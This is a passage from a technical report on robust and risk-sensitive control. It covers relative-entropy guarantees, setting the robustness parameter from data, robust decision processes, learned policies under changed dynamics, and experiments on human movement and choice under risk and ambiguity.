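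This makes the guarantee conservative. If the factor is 1.2 and the gusts follow the reference model, the robust rule has a cost of 1.97 per step, well below the guaranteed 2.37, and the LQG rule has a cost of 2.09. If the model is exactly right, the cost is 1.66 for the robust rule and 1.62 for the LQG rule. Petersen notes that designers often enlarge the set of errors to make the problem solvable, which may make the controller overly cautious.

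Some model errors are too large for any guarantee to cover. Petersen and colleagues prove that the linear problem has a solution if and only if a corresponding H-infinity problem has one. If the boat's helmsman cancels the whole predicted displacement, an error proportional to x remains. That error is guaranteed to shrink from one step to the next only if the unknown factor stays strictly between 0 and 2.

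Robustness makes the helmsman steer harder, but in other problems it makes the controller less aggressive. James (2003), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems*, cites a machine-replacement study in which the risk-neutral controller was more aggressive than the risk-sensitive and minimax ones.

Some systems allow a guarantee for each individual disturbance. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) studies systems whose state stays in a cone, such as stock levels that can't go negative. It establishes an exact link between risk-sensitive control and a game without random noise when the disturbance enters the dynamics and costs linearly, apart from a constant.

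Suppose that in a single step a workshop receives w new jobs, each costing 1, where w has a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The risk-sensitive cost is (e^θ − 1)/θ. This equals the most an opponent can achieve by picking w directly to maximize the cost minus a charge of (w ln w − w + 1)/θ. The actual cost therefore never exceeds the risk-sensitive cost plus the charge for the w that occurs. At θ = 0.5 the risk-sensitive cost is 1.30 and the charge for three jobs is 2.59, so the bound for three jobs is 3.89.

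### Setting β from data

A designer without a physical description of the error can use past records to choose β. Hansen and Sargent do this with detection-error probabilities, which measure how easily a statistician could confuse the worst-case model with the reference model. For a given β, they compute the worst-case model and suppose the statistician sees a record of fixed length and picks the model under which it is more likely. The detection-error probability is the average of the statistician's error rates when each model is true. If it is very low, the agent is guarding against a model that the statistician could almost certainly have ruled out from the record.

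At β = −0.098, the driver fears a flood chance of 0.4 instead of 0.2. With ten days of records, the statistician picks 0.4 if there were three or more floods and 0.2 otherwise. This rule is wrong 32 per cent of the time if the true chance is 0.2 and 17 per cent of the time if it is 0.4. The detection-error probability is the average of the two, about 24 per cent. It falls to 11 per cent with thirty days of records and to about 1 per cent with a hundred.

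Economists often choose a β that keeps this probability at 10 or 20 per cent. At β = −0.190, where the penalty-form driver changes roads, the probability is only 8 per cent after ten days. A driver who wants it to be at least 10 per cent would choose a β closer to zero and stay on the coast road.

Unlike using a fixed β, choosing β to keep the detection-error probability constant also makes the policy less cautious as data accumulate. For small β, the tilt lowers the average payoff by about |β|σ standard deviations, where σ is the standard deviation of the payoff. The ability to detect a given shift grows with the square root of the number of observations, so β must be halved whenever the amount of data quadruples.

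In the constraint form, a confidence region can set the budget instead. With two possible outcomes and T independent observations, the usual 95 per cent region contains roughly the models within 1.92/T nats of the observed frequency. This budget falls below 0.105 nats after about 18 days of records. If floods occurred on a fifth of those days, the driver can then take the coast road.

Both methods assume that the future will resemble the recorded period. A new dam upstream could change the chance of a flood by far more than the statistical error in an estimate from the old data.

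### Outcomes that the model rules out

No finite budget covers an outcome that p0 excludes, because the relative entropy is then infinite. Making β more negative doesn't help either.

This can easily happen with a model built from data. If a driver has seen ten dry days and uses the observed frequencies, the model gives a flood probability zero. The coast road is then worth 10 for every β, even minus infinity, the most pessimistic setting. Adding one imaginary flood and one imaginary dry day to the record raises the flood probability to 1/12. An opponent with a budget of 0.1 nats can then raise it to 0.23, which lowers the road's average value to 7.69 in the worst case. This fix works only if the driver has thought of floods.

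Other measures of distance can admit outcomes outside the model. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the amount of probability moved by how far it moves. With a small budget, the opponent could therefore shift some probability from the highest recorded water level to a slightly higher one. But the designer has to define distances between outcomes and loses the exponential formula that makes relative entropy convenient.

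### Other sets of models

Robust Markov decision processes use sets of models at every step of a plan. Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed their theory in papers published in 2005. For each state s and action a, the designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities, and the value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over p in the set of Σ p(s′) [R(s, a) + δV(s′)].

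This recursion requires rectangular sets, meaning that the opponent's choice at one step doesn't restrict its choices at others. Interval bounds, likelihood regions and relative-entropy balls all meet this requirement. With a relative-entropy ball, the planner again finds the minimum by searching over a single β. It repeats the search for each state and action, so each pair has its own β. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that the extra computation was modest.

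When the value at the next step has a small standard deviation σ, an opponent with a fixed budget does more harm than one with a fixed penalty. A small budget of η nats lowers the average by about σ√(2η), while a fixed penalty lowers the certainty equivalent by about |β|σ²/2. The opponent with a budget always uses all of it, whereas the opponent with a penalty barely changes the probabilities when σ is small.

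Conditional value-at-risk, also called average value at risk, also corresponds to a set of models. If it averages over the worst half of outcomes, the opponent may at most double the probability of any outcome, without a penalty. For the coast road, the opponent raises the chance of a flood from 0.2 to 0.4, and the value is 6.

Every model in this set lies within ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of p0. The relative-entropy ball of that radius contains the whole set and many other models, including one with a flood chance of 0.75, so the worst average over the ball is only 2.53. The difference is larger for rare events. If p0 gives an event a chance of one in a million, the set allows at most two in a million, while the ball allows almost 7 per cent. Conditional value-at-risk therefore gives little protection when the model badly underestimates the chance of a rare disaster.

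In 2012, Takayuki Osogami showed that exponential costs in Markov decision processes are equivalent to relative-entropy penalties. He also showed that certain risk measures applied at each step, including conditional value-at-risk, correspond to robust problems over sets of models. A risk measure can therefore provide robustness even if its designer never specified a set of models, but the designer should check which models the implied set contains.

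### Learned policies in changed simulators

Noorani and colleagues tested whether exponential criteria help a learned policy when the dynamics change after training. They used Cart-Pole, a standard simulated task in which the policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They trained small neural-network policies with a pole of length 0.5, then tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. Most policies trained for 2,000 episodes, and each evaluation used 1,000 test runs and ten independent repetitions.

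The first experiment compared REINFORCE, a basic method that learns from complete episodes, with exponential versions at β = −0.1 and β = +0.1. Average performance didn't differ significantly with the original pole. When the pole's length changed, the risk-neutral REINFORCE policy deteriorated quickly, while both exponential policies remained stable over a wider range of lengths, and the risk-averse one did best. An actor-critic method, which also learns a value for each state, gave a similar result. Its risk-neutral version needed 5,000 training episodes to perform about as well as the exponential versions did after 2,000.

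In Acrobot, where the policy swings up a jointed pendulum, training used a first link of length 1 and testing used lengths from 0.7 to 1.3. The risk-averse REINFORCE policy was again the most stable, but the risk-averse actor-critic was more robust only to small changes in length.

The guarantee only partly explains these results. The usual version of Cart-Pole has no random noise, so each state and action determine the next state exactly. A pole of another length leads to states that the training model rules out, which makes the relative entropy between the two sets of trajectories infinite. The bound can still apply to the total reward alone, because the reward's distributions before and after the change may overlap, but the designer then has to estimate how far apart they are.

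The bound can also be too loose to be useful when β is close to zero. One risk-averse actor-critic used β = −0.001, at which the bound subtracts 1,000 units of reward per nat of model error. With the usual reward of 1 per step and the discount factor of 0.99, the total reward can't exceed 100, so an error of 0.1 nats makes the bound useless.

The risk-seeking policies are also hard to explain as robust control. For positive β, the theorem limits only the chance of an unusually high reward, so it gives no guarantee against a low one. Noorani and colleagues suggest that the exponential makes learning more stable because its expansion contains a term that acts like a baseline, which is a standard way to reduce noise in the updates. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more stable training rather than caution.

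### A robust free energy model

*Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues, 2025) puts the constraint form directly into the agent's objective. In the paper's model, DR-FREE, the agent has a trained model p̄ of how the environment responds and a separate "generative model" q, which can represent a goal or preferred behaviour. The agent minimises its expected cost plus the relative entropy of what happens with respect to q. At each step, an opponent can choose any environment within η(x, u) nats of p̄, where x is the state and u the action, as long as q doesn't rule out the resulting outcomes.

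The objective already includes a relative entropy, so the opponent gains by moving away from p̄. For any environment p, the relative entropy from q equals the relative entropy from p̄ plus the average of ln(p̄/q) under p. If the outcomes vary continuously, the opponent uses its whole budget, which adds η(x, u) to the agent's cost. The remaining part, c̃(x, u), is the worst average of the future cost plus ln(p̄/q), which the agent finds with a one-dimensional search. It then chooses an action with probability proportional to

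q(u|x) exp(−c(u) − η(x, u) − c̃(x, u)),

where c(u) is the cost of the action. The randomness is that of a bounded agent with α = 1, while the environment has a fixed budget in place of the 2011 model's fixed β.

Shafiei and colleagues tested DR-FREE on small wheeled robots that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They trained the model on data with a deliberate error in the robot's position. In simulation, DR-FREE always reached the goal. An agent that trusted the model crashed unless the shortest path was clear, and planning further ahead didn't help. Given an accurate model, the robot succeeded even with a budget of zero. DR-FREE also worked on a physical robot, taking about 0.22 seconds to compute each action.

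The comparison with MaxDiff, a method related to maximum-entropy learning, is less decisive. Shafiei and colleagues compared DR-FREE and MaxDiff at a planning horizon of 2, where DR-FREE succeeded consistently and MaxDiff reached the goal in at most half of the runs. This shows that DR-FREE can compensate for a poorly chosen horizon, but MaxDiff succeeded in every run at its best settings.

Another experiment used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, with 30 trials for each method. DR-FREE had the highest average reward and never ended an episode early by entering an unhealthy state. The agent that treated its model as correct ended 6 per cent of episodes this way, MaxDiff 20 per cent and a third method 23 per cent. If each trial was one episode, 6 per cent is only about two failures, so the difference from DR-FREE's zero could easily be due to chance.

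A larger budget didn't always make the robot safer. When Shafiei and colleagues increased the budget by 50 per cent, a wheeled robot near the middle obstacle drove into it. As the budget increases, the term c̃ eventually stops growing, but η(x, u) continues to grow. With a large enough budget, the robot mainly avoids actions whose effects are uncertain, even if the alternative is a collision. DR-FREE takes the budget as an input, and its designers leave estimating it to future work.

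### Many agents facing the same Nature

A guarantee for one agent is harder to interpret when other agents also respond to the uncertainty. *Robust mean-field games under entropy-based uncertainty* (Delarue and Lavigne, 2026) studies this problem for a very large population. In a mean-field game, each agent responds to the distribution of the whole population but is too small to affect it. Nature opposes a typical agent by changing the weights of events.

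The penalty on Nature is a generalised entropy, which includes relative entropy as a special case. Nature's weights need not add up to one, so it can change the total weight of the future as well as the odds. For a fixed population distribution, the basic bound still holds, so the agent's cost under any admissible weights is at most its minimax cost plus the penalty for those weights. The guarantee does not cover events with probability zero under the reference model, because Nature cannot give them weight.

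Delarue and Lavigne define the population distribution differently from earlier work. Suppose investors care about their wealth relative to the average, and each one fears a crash. If the average comes from the reference model, an investor compares their own wealth after a crash with everyone else's wealth in normal times. Delarue and Lavigne instead calculate the average under the weights that Nature chooses, so the crash affects the other investors too. They prove that such an equilibrium exists, give conditions under which it is unique, and describe two kinds of finite-player games that it approximates.

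The bound covers only changes in Nature's weights while the population distribution stays fixed. If the other investors respond to a real crash by selling, the distribution moves away from the one the agent planned for, and the original penalty no longer limits the agent's loss.

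## Experiments on human movement and choice

People's behaviour when they steer, reach or bet may follow the certainty-equivalent formula, even though they don't calculate it. Before the 2011 derivation appeared, *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2010) tested whether the risk-sensitive controller described the movements of six people in a task much like the helmsman's.

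### Correcting harder when the noise is stronger

A virtual ball moved at constant speed towards a target line 15 cm away and reached it after one second. Random forces pushed the ball left and right, and participants moved a handle sideways to push it back. Each trial had a penalty in points, which grew with the square of the force they used and the square of the ball's final distance from the centre of the line. Participants tried to keep their average penalty as low as possible.

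The experiment had two noise levels and two penalties for force. An uncorrected ball would have missed by five times as much under the stronger noise as under the weaker noise. Each participant completed 1,400 trials. Nagengast and colleagues estimated the feedback gain by relating the force late in each trial to the ball's position and velocity 0.15 seconds earlier, a delay that allowed for reaction time.

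As in the boat problem, stronger noise should raise the gain of a risk-averse controller but not of a risk-neutral one. Under strong noise, five of the six participants had a significantly higher position gain when force was penalized lightly, and four did when it was penalized heavily. The velocity gain did not change significantly, but the risk-sensitive model predicts only a small change in it. Force also made up a larger share of the total cost under strong noise, so participants accepted more of this predictable cost to reduce the unpredictable part.

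Nagengast and colleagues tested three explanations that don't involve risk. First, participants might have pushed too hard because they had only partly adjusted to a change in how much force a given hand movement produced. The experimenters had made this change so that participants would move their hands about equally far at both noise levels. The early trials showed no sign of incomplete adjustment, although the comparison had only three participants in each group. Second, participants might have wanted the ball to hit the line at a right angle, but their corrections made such hits rarer. Third, reaction delay and imprecise vision might have changed the gain, but a simulated risk-neutral controller with a human reaction delay and imprecise vision had almost the same gain at both noise levels.

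Curved utility remains a possible explanation, since the exponential criterion is itself a curved utility function for points. A risk-neutral participant would also correct harder under strong noise if the discomfort of a miss grew faster than the square of the error, for instance with the fourth power. Nagengast and colleagues discuss an alternative cost function that levels off for large errors, which would have the opposite effect.

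The data also can't show whether participants disliked known noise or distrusted their model. Nagengast and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be evidence of robust control.

### Gambling with effort

*Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2011) then compared the exponential formula directly with curved utility and distorted probabilities. Participants chose between a fixed effort and a gamble. The fixed effort was to hold a handle 10 cm from its starting point against a spring-like force. In the gamble, participants aimed at a small target, then held the handle at a shorter distance if they hit it or a longer one if they missed. The researchers set the chance of a hit by adjusting the target's size to each person's accuracy.

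For each of five levels of variance, the experimenters looked for the average effort at which a participant chose the gamble half the time. They analysed data from 14 participants, after excluding one whose accuracy changed drastically during the experiment. Nine were risk-seeking, meaning they accepted a higher average effort when the effort was more variable. Two were risk-averse, and three were indistinguishable from risk-neutral.

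The main alternative to the exponential formula was prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, which combines a curved value function with distorted probabilities. The table compares the models by BIC and AIC, two standard scores for which lower is better. Both penalise extra parameters, BIC more heavily.

| Model | Parameters per participant, including choice noise | BIC | AIC |
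|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1 | 6256.1 | 6163.2 |
| Exponential | 2 | 6156.2 | 5970.6 |
| Prospect theory | 3 | 6293.9 | 6015.4 |

The exponential model scores best on both measures. Nagengast and colleagues also tested versions where perceived effort grows with the square or the square root of the force, and both fitted significantly worse than the linear version. This is evidence against two simple forms of curved utility, but the exponential formula can still be read as a third form.

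In this report's terms, the fitted β ranged from about 0.2 to −0.17 per centimetre. These values ranked participants in much the same order as the indifference points did, with a correlation of 0.91, but the two methods gave different estimates of how strong the risk attitudes were. For example, one participant's indifference points imply accepting an average of 12.9 cm at the highest variance, while their fitted β implies only about 11 cm.

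Overconfidence could also make a risk-neutral person look risk-seeking. Participants who overestimated their aim would take too many gambles, especially when a hit made a large difference to the effort. The actual hit rates matched the planned ones, but that doesn't show what participants believed about their chances.

### Aiming at a hidden target

Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration*, asked six people to hit a target whose sideways position varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Participants saw the target clearly, saw five dots scattered around it for 80 milliseconds, or saw nothing. They combined what they saw with what they had learned about the usual positions, relying more on past experience when the display was less informative, in line with Bayes' rule.

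The researchers then made the second half of the movement harder on one side than on the other. The resistance depended on where the participant crossed the target's line, so aiming towards the easy side saved effort. *Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality and Model Uncertainty*, Grau Moya's doctoral thesis (2016), gives the average shifts. Without any view of the target, participants aimed 8.1 mm further left when the left was easy and 8.0 mm further right when the right was easy. With the dots, the shifts were 2.2 and 3.2 mm, and with a clear view participants stayed within 1 mm of the target on average. Five of the six participants showed this pattern.

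In the risk-sensitive model, the shift is proportional to the variance that remains after the participant has seen the display. If participants averaged the dots perfectly, that variance would be 31 per cent of its value without the display. The measured shifts were 27 and 40 per cent of those without the display, so the model predicts their relative size fairly well. However, the shifts were optimistic, because participants aimed as if the target was probably on the easy side. The formula would therefore treat the environment as a helper rather than an opponent.

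A participant could be risk-neutral and still shift further when less certain of the target's position. Grau-Moya and colleagues rule out a risk-neutral explanation because a risk-neutral participant with a quadratic penalty for missing would shift by the same amount regardless of uncertainty. But the task scored only hits and misses, and a participant who cares only about hits loses little by aiming off-centre when the target could be almost anywhere. Aiming 5 mm from the best guess reduces the chance of a hit by about an eighth without a view and by about a third with the dots, but guarantees a miss with a clear view. The paper summarises the behaviour by saying that someone who will probably miss may as well choose a response with a smaller penalty, which fits this explanation too.

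The experiment doesn't isolate distrust of the model either. Participants didn't know the target's position, but they had learned through practice the distribution from which it was drawn anew on each trial. More data would not have removed this uncertainty, so it was closer to risk than to ambiguity.

### Known and unknown odds

*Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing* (Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun, 2016) came closer to separating the two attitudes. Sixteen people did an urn task based on Ellsberg's and a similar task with targets. In the urn task, they saw between 0 and 100 balls sampled from the unknown urn before choosing between it and the known one. Drawing a ball of the losing colour made the next movement harder. In the target task, they chose which of two bars to hit, one fully visible and the other partly or completely covered.

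In the main trials, both options had the same expected chance of success. Because the only possible outcomes were resistance and no resistance, curved utility could not explain a preference between equal chances. Such a preference had to come from the participant's beliefs or from a separate attitude to unknown odds.

Thirteen of the 16 participants significantly preferred the known urn when they saw no sampled balls. In the target task, 13 preferred the completely covered bar. Both preferences generally weakened as participants saw more of the unknown option. The free energy model predicts this when β applies only to the unknown composition or size.

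For each participant, Grau-Moya and colleagues fitted a parameter β for attitude to ambiguity and a parameter α for randomness in choice. This model fitted significantly better than expected utility with random choice. In the urn task it also had a lower BIC than a multiple-priors model (8139 against 8165). Their multiple-priors model used a single biased prior for each person, so the comparison is also a test against one kind of distorted belief.

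The target task could have changed people's attitude because the outcome depended on their own skill, or because they saw bars instead of balls. In a second experiment, 16 people, half of whom had taken part in the first, saw the bars, but a draw from an urn decided the outcome. Most still preferred the covered bar, so the display mattered more than the source of the uncertainty.

A control experiment with 25 people reversed the payoffs, making smaller bars better, to test whether participants believed that covered bars were large. With partly covered bars, participants still mostly preferred the uncertain option, which no single belief about its size can explain. With completely covered bars, they mostly switched to the visible bar, as they would if they believed the hidden bar was large. The free energy model couldn't reproduce both results with a single β. The apparent preference for ambiguity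 in the target task may therefore have come partly from a mistaken belief about size, especially when the bar was completely covered.

### Playing with a cautious partner

In a two-player game, the unknown probabilities can be those of the other player's choices. Grau-Moya, Hez, Pezzulo and Braun studied this in 2013 with a movement version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both pursue it, while either can catch a less valuable hare alone. A player who fears that the partner will go after a hare has a reason to do the same.

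Each participant played against a computer, and the researchers varied the computer's attitude to uncertainty about the participant's strategy. Grau Moya reports that people's choices depended strongly on this attitude, which could move the pair towards or away from cooperation. He also reports that the results fitted the information-theoretic model and differed from the repeated best replies of fictitious play.

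The experiment shows that one player's distrust of its model can affect what the other player does. It doesn't measure how much people distrust their own models, because the adjustable parameter belonged to the computer. A person could respond to the computer's choices without knowing that they resulted from caution.

### Whether a fitted attitude is stable

The fitted parameter can be fairly stable within one task. In the ball experiment, the estimates of θ under the two penalties on force were consistent for five of the six participants. But a change of task can reverse a person's attitude. In the first ambiguity experiment, 11 of the 16 people preferred the known urn in one task and the completely covered bar in the other, and only three had the same attitude in both.

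Participants in the ball task were mostly risk-averse, while those who gambled with effort were mostly risk-seeking. Nagengast and colleagues suggest that people may be overconfident about noise in their own movements but wary of noise from outside. The later ambiguity experiments give some reason to doubt this, because changing the source of the uncertainty made little difference when the display stayed the same. The two earlier tasks also differed in other ways, including whether the penalty was lost points or physical effort.

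Work on related movement tasks suggests that practice and information don't easily remove such tendencies. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice* (2016) found that people still planned suboptimally after 2,250 trials. One risk-seeking participant kept much the same pattern of timing throughout, which may reflect a rule of thumb rather than an attitude to risk. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* (2019) found that showing people the variability of their own movements did not improve their planning, so ignorance of that variability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

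Attitudes to risk and ambiguity also seem at least partly separate. *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the two differ in both behaviour and brain activity, and reports that seeing other people's choices affects them differently. A β fitted to one task is therefore a poor predictor of the same person's behaviour in another.

### A good fit is not evidence of an imagined opponent

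These experiments support the formula as a description of behaviour in particular tasks, but they don't show that people imagine an opponent. Grau-Moya and colleagues say that their equation for an option's value can equally be read as anticipating the choice of a bounded rational opponent, so a good fit can't favour that reading over the one in which people distrust their model. Many participants also had a positive β, which under the opponent reading would require them to imagine a helper.

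A direct test would have to change what people believe about who or what set the odds. Participants could choose between the same urns after learning whether a machine or a rival had filled the unknown one. If people already assume that a rival filled every unknown urn, this information should make little difference to their choices.
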